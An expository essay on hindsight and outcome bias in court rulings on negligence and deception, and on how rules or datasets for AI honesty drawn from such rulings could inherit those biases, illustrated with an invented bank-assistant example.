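# Hindsight bias in decided deception cases and its effect on AI specifications

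## The basic ideas: hindsight, deception cases and AI specifications

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more probable, or easier to foresee, after learning that it happened. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and lawyers worry about it because courts usually judge conduct after something has gone wrong. Some researchers propose deriving rules for AI systems from decided cases, which are disputes that a court, jury or tribunal has ruled on, and deception is an obvious field to try. If the people who decided those cases overestimated how foreseeable the harm was, rules or training examples drawn from the cases may pass that error on to the AI system.

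An AI specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for a developer to train or test the system against it. "Be honest" is too vague because it leaves open how much a speaker may leave out, whether a true statement that creates a false impression is dishonest, and whether an innocent mistake is a breach. Courts have had to settle such questions in concrete disputes, and they have recorded the facts and their reasons. They have also developed terms for the difficult parts. A statement or omission is *material* if it is likely to affect the recipient's decision. *Scienter* is the guilty state of mind that fraud requires, such as knowledge of falsity or recklessness. Deception law therefore gives developers worked examples that don't depend on their own taste.

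Judging an act *ex ante* means using only the information available when the decision was made, while judging it *ex post* means judging it afterwards, knowing the outcome. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, note that under the law of many nations a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. The difficulty is that courts apply this ex ante standard after the outcome is known. An AI system, by contrast, must follow its rules before anyone knows the outcome.

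### A bank's answer about fees

In an invented case, a bank's AI assistant answers a customer's question about fees by giving the general rule and omitting an exception. The exception applies to 2 in every 1,000 customers who receive this answer, and it costs each of them an unexpected $500. The assistant cannot tell which customers these are. It could list every exception every time, but each reader would then lose the equivalent of $2 in time and in information missed among the detail.

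The expected loss from the short answer is 0.002 × $500, or $1 per customer. The fuller answer avoids that loss but costs $2 per customer. On these numbers the omission is reasonable, and it remains so until the probability of the loss reaches 0.4%, where the expected loss is also $2.

American lawyers know this comparison as the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose. Write *B* for the burden of a precaution, *P* for the probability of harm without it and *L* for the size of the loss. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

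*B* < *P* × *L*.

For the bank, *B* is $2 and *P* × *L* is $1, so the condition fails.

The formula models reasonable care, but many rules on deception work differently. A speaker who knowingly lies cannot defend the lie by saying it saved each listener two dollars' worth of reading. Under some rules, a court asks only whether a statement was likely to mislead, however careful the speaker was. The formula also puts reading time and lost money on one scale, and it ignores that the $500 loss falls on two people while everyone spends time reading the longer answer. A reader could reasonably object to that. The formula is useful here because it includes a probability, and a modest error in that probability (anything more than a doubling) reverses the verdict on the bank.

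### Three distortions

Suppose one of the two unlucky customers sues, and a judge looks back at the answer. The judge's assessment can go wrong in several ways that people often confuse.

Hindsight bias raises the judge's estimate of the probability. Knowing that this customer lost $500, the judge comes to believe that a loss was likelier than 2 in 1,000, and once the estimate passes 4 in 1,000, the omission looks careless. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. A judge with this bias accepts the 2 in 1,000 figure and both cost figures, but still rates the answer lower because the customer lost money. A selection effect is a difference between the cases someone observes and all the conduct those cases are taken to represent, and it requires no mistake by the judge. The other 998 customers read the same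 words, lost nothing and had no reason to sue. Anyone who collects rulings will therefore see the short answer only in cases where a customer lost money, and may conclude that short answers usually cause losses.

The distinction matters because correcting one distortion can leave the others in place. Reliable statistics on the exception might correct an inflated probability, but they would do little for a judge who already believes them and condemns the answer anyway. Even if every judge were perfectly unbiased, the file of rulings would still not include the 998.

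### How knowledge of the outcome inflates a probability

The experimental evidence on hindsight bias goes back to a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage concerned the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and it contained points in favour of each side. Fischhoff listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory and two kinds of stalemate. The Before group read only the passage. Four After groups also read a sentence that reported one of the endings as fact. The reported ending was different for each group, so three of the four read a false report. All the students then divided 100% among the four endings according to how probable each was in the light of the passage.

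The Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The other three endings also received higher probabilities from students who had read that they happened. A Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4%, and the two stalemates rose from 32.3% to 48.0% and from 12.3% to 27.0%. The four raised figures add up to about 171%, so they cannot all be right, because only one of the endings could happen. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four events, which gave 24 comparisons. The probability rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an ending had happened multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5, and the factor tended to be larger for less likely endings.

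Knowing the ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no ending rated the relevance of this detail at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.78. In a suit against the bank, the omitted exception is the detail most likely to seem more relevant in hindsight, although Fischhoff did not test omissions.

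Two further experiments more closely resemble a court's task. In one, students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have without it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who had not read one. The average rise fell from 10.8 points to 9.2 in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, but neither reduction was statistically significant. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article on negligence, describes a similar task for jurors, who must put themselves in the defendant's position at the time of the conduct and will find this very difficult if they know the outcome.

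Fischhoff's figures can only illustrate how hindsight might affect the bank's case, because the average probabilities in his Before groups ran from 6.3% to 44% and he tested nothing near 2 in 1,000. Multiplying the probability of a loss by 1.96 raises it from 0.2% to 0.39% and gives an expected loss of $1.96, which is four cents too low to make the omission look negligent. With a factor of 3.5, the expected loss is about $3.50 and the omission looks negligent. Adding 10.8 percentage points instead raises the expected loss to $55. The judgment of the bank therefore depends heavily on how the bias behaves at low probabilities.

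Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; the pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12. The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), also failed to replicate the result, but its description is so similar to that of the Brazilian study that the two may share a sample.

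But the other evidence for the bias is broad. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and finds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. It is hard to doubt that the bias exists, but the 1975 figures are a poor guide to how large it will be in a new setting.

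### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). *Foreseeability* is a belief about one's own powers of prediction ("I knew it would happen"). In the suit against the bank, memory distortion would mostly be a problem with witnesses, such as an employee who remembers warning about the exception more firmly than she did. The judge, who made no forecast, is at risk from the other two levels and may conclude that the exception was bound to catch somebody and that any competent bank would have seen it coming. Roese and Vohs concede that the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse, so the scheme is better treated as a list of things to look for than as settled psychology.

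They also report that hindsight bias grows with the quality of the story that connects the events. This is a problem for anyone who learns from judgments, because a court's statement of facts is often such a story and ends with the harm.

People should still learn from outcomes. Roese and Vohs consider this knowledge appropriate for guiding current action and future plans, but misleading for assessing what a past decision-maker should have known. Suppose the bank learns from complaints that the exception applies to 6 customers in 1,000. The expected loss is then $3, and the bank should change the answer. That does not show the earlier omission was careless, if the bank had good grounds for believing the figure was 2 in 1,000. Specifications govern future conduct, so the people who write them may use everything they learn from cases about how often a kind of statement does harm. It would be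 a mistake to infer that frequency from a single loss.

### When everyone knows the probability

Fischhoff's students misjudged how likely an outcome had been. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, removed that source of error by stating the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with instructions to evaluate the quality of the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but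 those seven still showed the bias.

Outcomes also changed students' ratings in another of the experiments, which used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. The students might have suspected the physician of knowing something more, but with a fair wheel there is nothing more to know. In one gamble, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

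This finding has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, presented the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings were 1.10 standard deviations higher after success than after failure when the physician made the decision, and 0.77 higher when the patient did. However, they used only one scenario, and neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group that learned no outcome in the heart case. We therefore can't tell how much the death lowers ratings and how much survival raises them. For courts, the effect of the death is what matters, because people seldom sue over operations that went well.

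Baron and Hershey think it is not always a bias to count a bad result against the decision. When the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. They add that judging by results is most useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about the information they had. A fraud trial comes close to this situation, so a court that infers something about a defendant's knowledge from the harm that followed may be reasoning well.

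In the bank's case the inference is unnecessary, because the probability, the size of the loss and the assistant's inability to pick out the two customers are all in the *decision-time record*, meaning the facts available to the actor when it acted. Real records are less complete. The less complete a record is, the more a court can legitimately learn from the outcome, and the harder it is for readers of the ruling to tell sound inference from bias.

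### From the act to the trained model

Baron and Hershey remark in passing that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. People do not usually sue over acts that turn out well either, which introduces selection into the chain that runs from an act to a harm, a dispute, a ruling, then a rule or dataset, and finally a trained model. Hindsight and outcome bias can enter at the ruling, and again if whoever labels the case for a dataset knows how it ended. Researchers have measured distortions at single links, but no known study follows an error in deception cases along the whole chain, so the path from a skewed ruling to a skewed model is an inference.

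Suppose the bank's assistant gives 1,000 customers the same short answer, and two of them lose $500 each. One pays and forgets about it, but the other sues, and a court finds the answer misleading. A developer looking for material on honesty reads the ruling and writes a *case-derived specification*, a rule generalised from decided cases. This one requires the assistant to state every exception that could cost the customer money. Or the developer labels the answer deceptive and adds it to a *case-derived dataset*, a collection of examples whose texts or labels come from legal cases. A model that learns from either one may start to recite the exceptions to every customer. Over the next 1,000 customers, that would save $1,000 in fees but cost $2,000 in time and missed information.

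## What experiments show about judges and jurors who know the outcome

Fischhoff's students only had to estimate how a colonial war would end. A juror in a negligence case has to estimate a probability, compare it with the cost of a precaution, and reach a verdict. To find out whether hindsight bias affects the verdict, researchers invent a case, tell only some participants about the harm, and compare the two groups' decisions. Most participants have been lay people, and the few experiments with professional judges have produced conflicting results.

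### The Duluth flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) presented a case based on the Hand formula to 76 Stanford undergraduates, using a 30-minute tape with slides. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter, and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge during the months when no boats pass. Ice or debris could jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution is worth taking if the chance of a preventable flood in any year is above 10%. The students heard that threshold before they decided.

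Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a hearing of the city's planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard it as a civil trial, in which the city had decided against hiring an operator. During the bridge's first winter, a loose barge and chunks of ice dammed the river, which flooded a bakery, and the owner sued. The same actors gave nearly the same testimony in the same order in both versions. The students at the trial had to judge the probability of a flood from the information available when the city decided. For 25 of them, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently.

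Six of the 25 students at the hearing (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of the 26 students who heard no warning (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring one, as did 14 of the 25 who heard the warning (56.0%). Most students at the trial therefore faulted the city for a choice that three-quarters of the students at the hearing would have made. With the two trial groups pooled, the gap between the trial and the hearing is 33 percentage points, but the sample is small, and a rough 95% interval runs from 11 to 54 points.

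Kamin and Rachlinski detected no benefit from the warning. This agrees with Fischhoff's later conclusion about warnings, but each group had only about 25 students, so the estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with any effect from a drop of almost 29 percentage points in findings of liability to a rise of about 25. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the students missed the instruction or did not follow it. In the earlier studies that had reduced the bias, participants had to give reasons why events might have turned out differently.

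The students also estimated the probability of a flood. Kamin and Rachlinski report separate averages for those who favoured the precaution and those who did not. Weighted by group size, these give an overall average of about 9.1% at the hearing and 12.9% at the trial. A rise of less than four points was enough to push the average over the threshold because the case was close from the start. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. The same proportional rise would take the bank's 0.2% to about 0.28%, and the bank's omission would still look reasonable.

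It is less clear that the inflated probability produced the verdicts. Among students who favoured the precaution, the average estimate was 15.85% at the hearing and 17.78% at the trial. Among those who rejected it, the averages were 7.03% and 6.53%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match it. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that their data cannot rule this out, but they still think hindsight bias drove the decisions. If some students did choose the verdict first, the 33 points include some outcome bias as well.

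### Close cases and easy cases

Other lay experiments have produced smaller effects. *Hindsight Evidence*, a 2016 law article by Wittlin, reviews several of them. In one, by LaBine and LaBine (1996), participants decided whether a therapist had done enough to stop a dangerous psychiatric patient from hurting others. Of those who read that the patient became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those who read no outcome and 6% of those who read that there was no violence. Each group had roughly 100 people.

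Unlike the heart-operation experiments, the therapist experiment included a group that was told no outcome, so it could show how much of the effect came from the bad ending. Most of it did. Compared with that group, people told of violence found the therapist negligent more often, by 15 percentage points, and people told of a peaceful ending did so less often, by three points. About three-quarters of the people who knew about the violence still did not find the therapist negligent.

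Knowledge of the outcome can also help a defendant. Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) asked students and adults called for jury service to assess a suit against police officers for an illegal search. According to Wittlin, 92% of those who were not told the result, or were told that the police found nothing, sided with the person searched. Among those told that the police found incriminating evidence, 83% did. The legality of a search does not depend on what it turns up, so the result should not have affected their judgments.

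Wittlin sensibly concludes from the spread of results that knowing the outcome makes about a third of participants change sides in close cases, but changes far fewer verdicts in cases where people largely agree without knowing it. She also cites two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The first, from 1991, covered 122 studies and found a small effect, and the second, from 2004, covered 95 and found a small to medium one. "Small" is a little misleading, because the 1991 estimate was that the bias could change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in an unfamiliar task. The upper end of that range would be enough to reverse many close votes.

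A jury may also magnify a shift in individual opinion. Wittlin notes that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. If twelve jurors voted independently at the rates in the Duluth experiment, a first-ballot majority would favour the precaution in about 1% of juries that had not heard of the flood and about 58% of juries that had. Deliberation might then correct the majority's view or strengthen it. Kamin and Rachlinski had students decide alone, and wrote that nobody yet knew how group discussion affects the bias. They added that most civil cases settle before trial, so the judgments of individual lawyers and mediators may matter more than those of juries.

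### The railroad case and Lempert's reply

Another mock-jury experiment and the dispute about it concern punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a videotape about a railroad that a federal safety agency had ordered to stop using a hazardous section of track. One-third of the participants did not know of any accident and decided whether the order should stand. The rest learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Half of all participants answered as jurors and half as private citizens.

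Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), compared these citizens with 95 state judges enrolled in a course on law and economics. Among the 277 citizens, the share who decided against the railroad rose from 33% without knowledge of the accident to 67% with it. Among the judges, it rose from 15% to 25%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that experience makes judges less susceptible to the bias and recommended that judges rather than juries decide on punitive damages.

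Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, attacked both the finding and the recommendation. He obtained the scripts and some unpublished figures from Hastie, and split the citizens according to the role they had played:

| Participants | Against the railroad, accident unknown | Against the railroad, accident known | Estimated chance of a serious accident, unknown | Estimated chance, known |
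|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens acting as jurors (51 and 87 people) | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens giving their own opinion (51 and 88) | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges (47 and 47) | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

People acting as jurors are the proper comparison for judges. Knowing the outcome moved the jurors' verdicts by 22 points and the judges' by 10. The difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so samples of this size can't show that judges are less biased. Probability estimates rose by similar amounts, 19 points among the jurors and 16 among the judges, which also gives little evidence that judges are less biased. Hastie and Viscusi expected that a larger sample would have made the effect on the judges' verdicts significant.

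The judges differed from the citizens in their starting point. They thought an accident less likely and required stronger grounds to punish. No judge who knew about the accident decided against the railroad unless that judge's own estimate of the expected loss was at least 3.65 times the cost of repairing the track. With a standard this demanding, hindsight can raise a judge's estimate of the probability without changing the verdict. Lempert suspects that judges who choose a course in law and economics may also be friendlier to business than most.

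His strongest objection is that the two groups read different facts. People who did not know about the accident read twice that no train had ever derailed at the bridge. They also read that derailments usually do little damage, and that many trains include a single tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. People who knew about the accident were not told that derailments usually do little damage. They read that a tank car of detergent had fallen and punctured, and that the spill had devastated a trout hatchery. Someone with no hindsight bias could have estimated a higher risk after reading the second version.

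The two groups of participants also had different tasks. One group decided whether a government order should stand, and some of them may simply dislike such orders. The other group considered punitive damages and learned that the railroad had already been negligent, which strongly suggested that it should have foreseen the accident. They also had to judge what an expert railroad should have known, while the first group could rely on their own estimate of the danger.

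These objections make the 34-point gap a poor measure of hindsight bias. They apply less to the Duluth experiment, where the testimony was practically identical and no court had found the city negligent. But that experiment also compared a committee's choice with a trial. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that a hearing calls for an honest estimate while a trial draws attention to blame. They reply that the practical result is the same for a defendant, who must make the choice in the first setting and defend it in the second. That is a good answer for anyone interested in how courts behave, but it does not establish that misjudged probability caused the difference.

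Exxon helped fund Hastie and Viscusi's research while it faced a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Hastie and Viscusi disclosed the funding, and Lempert, who had once written a paper with Hastie, vouches for his integrity. But Lempert worries about which questions a company with billions at stake chooses to fund. Not every result suited the company's argument. Hastie, Schkade and Payne found that the size of the damage, $240,000 or $24 million, had no effect on any measure, including how readily jurors punished the railroad.

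Short invented cases also leave out parts of a real trial that could change the size of the bias. The railroad video lasted fifteen minutes, with a script of under 3,000 words. In a real trial, Lempert argues, defence lawyers would spend far longer reconstructing what the defendant knew, and jurors would discuss it with one another. Either could reduce the bias. But a real trial could also increase it, because there is a real victim, and Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with the quality of the story connecting the events. The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak estimates of how often real courts err.

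### Professional judges

The railroad experiment did not settle the question for judges, and results in later experiments have varied by task. Wittlin summarises a series by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. In one experiment, federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how likely they would have been to predict that result. In another, administrative law judges considered whether a store had detained a Black teenager because of his race. They were more likely to say that it had when he turned out to have no stolen goods on him.

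But in a study of about 900 state and federal judges, the bias did not appear: judges were as likely to find that the police had probable cause for a search whether or not they knew what it had uncovered. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that judges often rule on searches and have many precedents to follow, whereas they rarely have to predict the outcome of an appeal. Practice with one kind of question would not necessarily protect a judge from the bias on another.

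In the experiment closest to an ordinary negligence ruling, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave a criminal case to 84 judges in Germany, recruited at training courses. The judges were about 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience. Half of the design compared judges who read about the harm with judges who did not. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary of the study, reports that the judges who knew the outcome considered the harm significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

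Oeberst and Goeckenjan's statistical analysis suggests that the higher foreseeability ratings account for the additional findings of negligence, a link the Duluth data left uncertain. However, this kind of analysis cannot rule out that some judges decided on negligence first and adjusted their ratings to match. The two groups also did not differ significantly when asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think this question may have meant different things to people who had a particular harm in mind and people who had to imagine one.

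Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias comes from careful thought about causes. A person who wants to explain an event looks for earlier facts that point towards it and gives little weight to facts that point the other way. According to Palo Alto University, they report that the bias does not arise when people lack the mental resources for this reasoning. If they are right, more time and effort will not remove the bias unless the judge also works through how the same facts could have led elsewhere. A judge who writes a reasoned ruling after a harm puts much effort into explaining that harm, so a well-reasoned judgment may still be biased.

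The experiments show that lay people shift their verdicts once they know the outcome, and that judges do so on some questions. The cases involve accidents, violence, searches and similar matters. None of the experiments described here tested whether a misleading statement looks more dishonest to people who know the listener lost money. Extending these findings to deception seems reasonable where a verdict depends on what was foreseeable or on what the speaker must have known, but it is an inference.

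### When a bad outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result can be some evidence of a bad decision, and Wittlin develops that point into a framework for courts. Her opening example is a lawsuit against a police officer who shot a driver who was reaching into his coat. The driver turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the federal appeals court held that this fact was irrelevant, because the jury must not know more than the officer knew. The dissenting judges replied that it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description of the movement.

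Wittlin agrees with the dissenters on the principle. She calls an outcome *hindsight evidence* when a party offers it to prove how likely it was or how well someone decided. An outcome is relevant if it is more likely under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. Careless people cause harm more often than careful people, so harm is some evidence of carelessness.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 actors are careless, and that careless conduct leads to harm 5% of the time and careful conduct 1% of the time. The careless actors then cause 10 harms and the 800 careful ones cause 8. Someone who knows only that an actor caused harm should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to 10/18, or 56%. Equivalently, multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by the ratio of the two harm rates (5%/1% = 5) gives odds of 5 to 4.

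This large change is rational, and an experimenter would be wrong to label every such change a bias. But the change is a weak basis for a verdict. A court that had no other evidence and needed only a probability above 50% would find against all 18 actors, including the 8 who had been careful. The size of the change also depends heavily on the gap between the two harm rates. If careful actors caused harm 4% of the time, the probability of carelessness would rise only to 24%.

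Anyone who works from court records can also mistakenly count the harm twice. Wittlin points out that every negligence suit includes an alleged injury, so the defendants are more likely than people in general to have been careless. In the example, the 56% already takes the harm into account. A reader who starts from 56% and then treats the harm as new evidence multiplies the odds by five a second time and arrives at 86%.

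Outcomes can be evidence of dishonesty as well as of carelessness. Wittlin imagines three advisers who each recommend a supposedly safe investment, and the investments lose 2%, 40% and 99% of their value. The 2% loss is barely evidence of anything, because competent advisers' picks also have small losses. The 99% loss may point to fraud, since even a negligent adviser would rarely lose so much. Courts often lack direct evidence of scienter, so they may have to rely on clues like these.

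Wittlin's argument even casts some doubt on the Duluth result. At the trial, the current dock inspector testified that no boat had broken loose in winter during his ten years in the job. His retired predecessor remembered four or five occasions in 40 years, but could not describe them. Four in 40 years is 10% a year, which is the threshold, although a loose boat would not always cause a flood. A barge breaking loose in the bridge's first winter makes it more reasonable to believe the retired inspector. Some of the students may therefore have legitimately used the outcome to learn about facts that existed before the city decided.

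They may also have learned about the bridge. Suppose someone puts the yearly risk of a flood at about 9.1%, but no more firmly than if they had seen 11 winters, one of them with a flood. A flood the next winter should raise the estimate to 2/12, or 16.7%, which is a bigger rise than the students' averages showed. However, the students had to estimate the probability from the information available before the flood, so their error, if they made one, was answering a different question. An estimate of 16.7% would help Duluth decide whether to hire an operator next year, but it would be a poor guide to whether the city was negligent last year.

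Lempert makes a similar point about risk in general. He observes that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people could probably estimate the danger of a cold-weather launch far better than before. He contrasts such rare events with a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. One more reaction should hardly change anyone's estimate, and a jury that put the risk higher would be showing a real bias. He suspects that a well-established rate might protect a jury from this bias. An experiment by Kelman, Fallas and Folger (1998), which Wittlin cites, gives him some support. When participants could calculate the earlier probability with confidence, learning the outcome did not change their estimate of it.

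The usefulness of a bad outcome as evidence therefore depends on what else the judge knows. Wittlin says that it deserves less weight when better evidence is available, just as a witness's memory of a crash adds little to a video of it. She also says that outcomes can help with questions of fact but not with the standard that people should meet. For example, a father who bets his children's savings on black at roulette has a 52.6% chance of losing, and whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent.

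A complete log of a conversation with an AI system can serve the same purpose as the video. If the log records what the system knew, what the customer asked and what the system answered, the customer's loss adds no evidence about the conduct, though it can still be evidence about the risk. Wittlin would add an exception, because a record may not capture everything a skilled observer would have noticed at the time. She gives the example of a defendant who says that a man's face and posture made her fear he had a knife. Even with a photograph of the moment, the discovery of a knife is some evidence that the defendant judged him correctly. The exception matters when a log leaves out signals the system had, such as a customer's tone of voice. It does not apply in the bank's case, because nothing in the conversation could have identified the two unlucky customers.

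The bank believes that 2 in 1,000 customers will lose $500, and it can express its confidence in that estimate with a *Beta distribution*. Beta(2, 998) describes roughly the confidence that would come from seeing 2 customers with a loss and 998 without. Its average is 2/1,000, or 0.20%. If the next customer suffers a loss, the distribution becomes Beta(3, 998), with an average of 3/1,001, or 0.30%. The expected loss rises from $1 to about $1.50 per customer, which is still below the $2 cost of the fuller answer. The break-even probability is still 0.4%, and the average would exceed it only after three losses in a row.

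A single loss would change the estimate much more if the same figure were based on less experience. A belief with the weight of only 100 customers, Beta(0.2, 99.8), also averages 0.20%, but one loss raises that average to about 1.2% and the expected loss to nearly $6. A bank in that position should give the fuller answer from then on.

Even raising the estimate from 0.20% to 0.30% is too much, because it treats the person who sued as if she were just the next customer. In practice the bank hears about her because she lost money, so it also has to count the customers who did not. If she is the only one of the next 500 customers to lose money, the average is 3/1,500, which is still 0.20%, and the bank has no reason to change its estimate.

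## Where outcome knowledge enters the legal test for deception

In the experiments described so far, people mostly judged whether a harm such as a flood or derailment was foreseeable. A court in a deception case decides other questions, such as whether a statement was false, what the speaker knew and how much the listener would have cared. Hindsight bias inflates probability estimates, so it threatens answers that depend on a probability far more than the others. The same ruling may therefore be sound on whether the statement was false but distorted on what the speaker knew.

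### Four tests for deception

In common-law fraud, the plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact with scienter and intended the listener to rely on it, and that the listener relied on it and suffered a loss. Recklessness is enough for scienter. *Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5* (Donelson and Prentice, 2012) traces this rule to the English case of *Derry v. Peek* (1889) and the American Restatement of Torts of 1938. Under the Restatement, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker presents it as fact while aware that it is only a belief and might be wrong.

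*Negligent misrepresentation* does not require scienter. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

US securities fraud covers false statements and omissions of material facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The main provisions are section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and rule 10b-5, issued under it. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that carelessness does not violate them, so plaintiffs must prove scienter.

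The fourth test comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC (1983) explained it in a Policy Statement on Deception. As the FTC (2016) later restated the test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers in that situation and is material to what they do or decide. The agency does not have to prove an intention to deceive or, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline of FTC law, actual injury.

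| Element | Where it matters | How knowing the outcome can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity when spoken | Fraud, negligent misrepresentation, securities fraud | Hardly at all, unless the statement was a forecast |
| Materiality | Fraud, securities fraud, FTC | A remote possibility looks important once it has happened |
| Duty to disclose | Omissions under any of the tests | The missing fact looks like one that any honest speaker would have mentioned |
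| Scienter | Fraud, securities fraud | "It was predictable" becomes "they predicted it" |
| Reasonable care | Negligent misrepresentation | The error looks easier to foresee and prevent |
| Reliance | Fraud, negligent misrepresentation, securities fraud | The listener's trust looks foolish, which helps the defendant |
| Likely to mislead | FTC | Known victims make misunderstanding look more common |
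| Loss | Fraud, negligent misrepresentation, private securities suits | No distortion, because the loss is what the plaintiff has to prove |

The negligence experiments directly support only the entry on reasonable care. The other entries are inferences from how the bias works, and some are firmer than others.

### From falsity to state of mind

Falsity is the element least exposed to hindsight bias because it depends on facts that existed when the speaker spoke. If a seller says that a car has had one owner and it has had three, the statement is false whether or not the car later crashes. Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004), in *Fraud by Hindsight*, quote a federal appeals court's view that later events neither make a true statement fraudulent nor excuse a materially false one that happens to come true. Forecasts are harder to judge because failure alone does not make them fraudulent.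 Investors have to argue that the forecast was unreasonable when the company made it, and a judge must then estimate how likely failure was at the time.

Materiality often requires the same kind of estimate. Gulati and colleagues focus on *contingent* information, which matters only because of what it might lead to, such as early complaints about a new product or preliminary talks about a merger. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both the probability of such an event and its size. Suppose a takeover would add $20 to the price of a share and had a 5% chance of happening when the company kept quiet about the talks. News of the talks was then worth about $1 a share. But a judge who knows that the takeover went ahead may put the earlier chance at 30% as a result. That judge would value the news at $6 a share and might well see the silence as concealment.

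In *Basic*, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have left less room for hindsight. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, had held that companies need not disclose merger talks until the parties agree on the price and structure of the deal. A court can check the date of that agreement years later without estimating anything, but the rule also lets a company stay silent about talks that are very likely to succeed.

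The duty to disclose raises a similar problem, because a speaker must often add a fact if omitting it would make the rest misleading. Fischhoff's students thought a detail more relevant after reading an ending that it seemed to explain. A judge who learns of a loss may likewise see the omitted detail as the one thing the customer needed to hear.

Scienter further requires that managers foresaw a collapse or were reckless in failing to, not merely that they should have foreseen it. Gulati and colleagues therefore expect hindsight to have a weaker effect on scienter than on materiality. They knew of only one experiment on the point, the railroad study by Hastie and Viscusi, and they acknowledge that Lempert criticized it severely. They also concede that the two elements overlap in practice. Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of a manager's thoughts at the start of a suit, so judges apply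 what amounts to a materiality test with a higher threshold, asking whether the missing information was so obviously important that silence was reckless.

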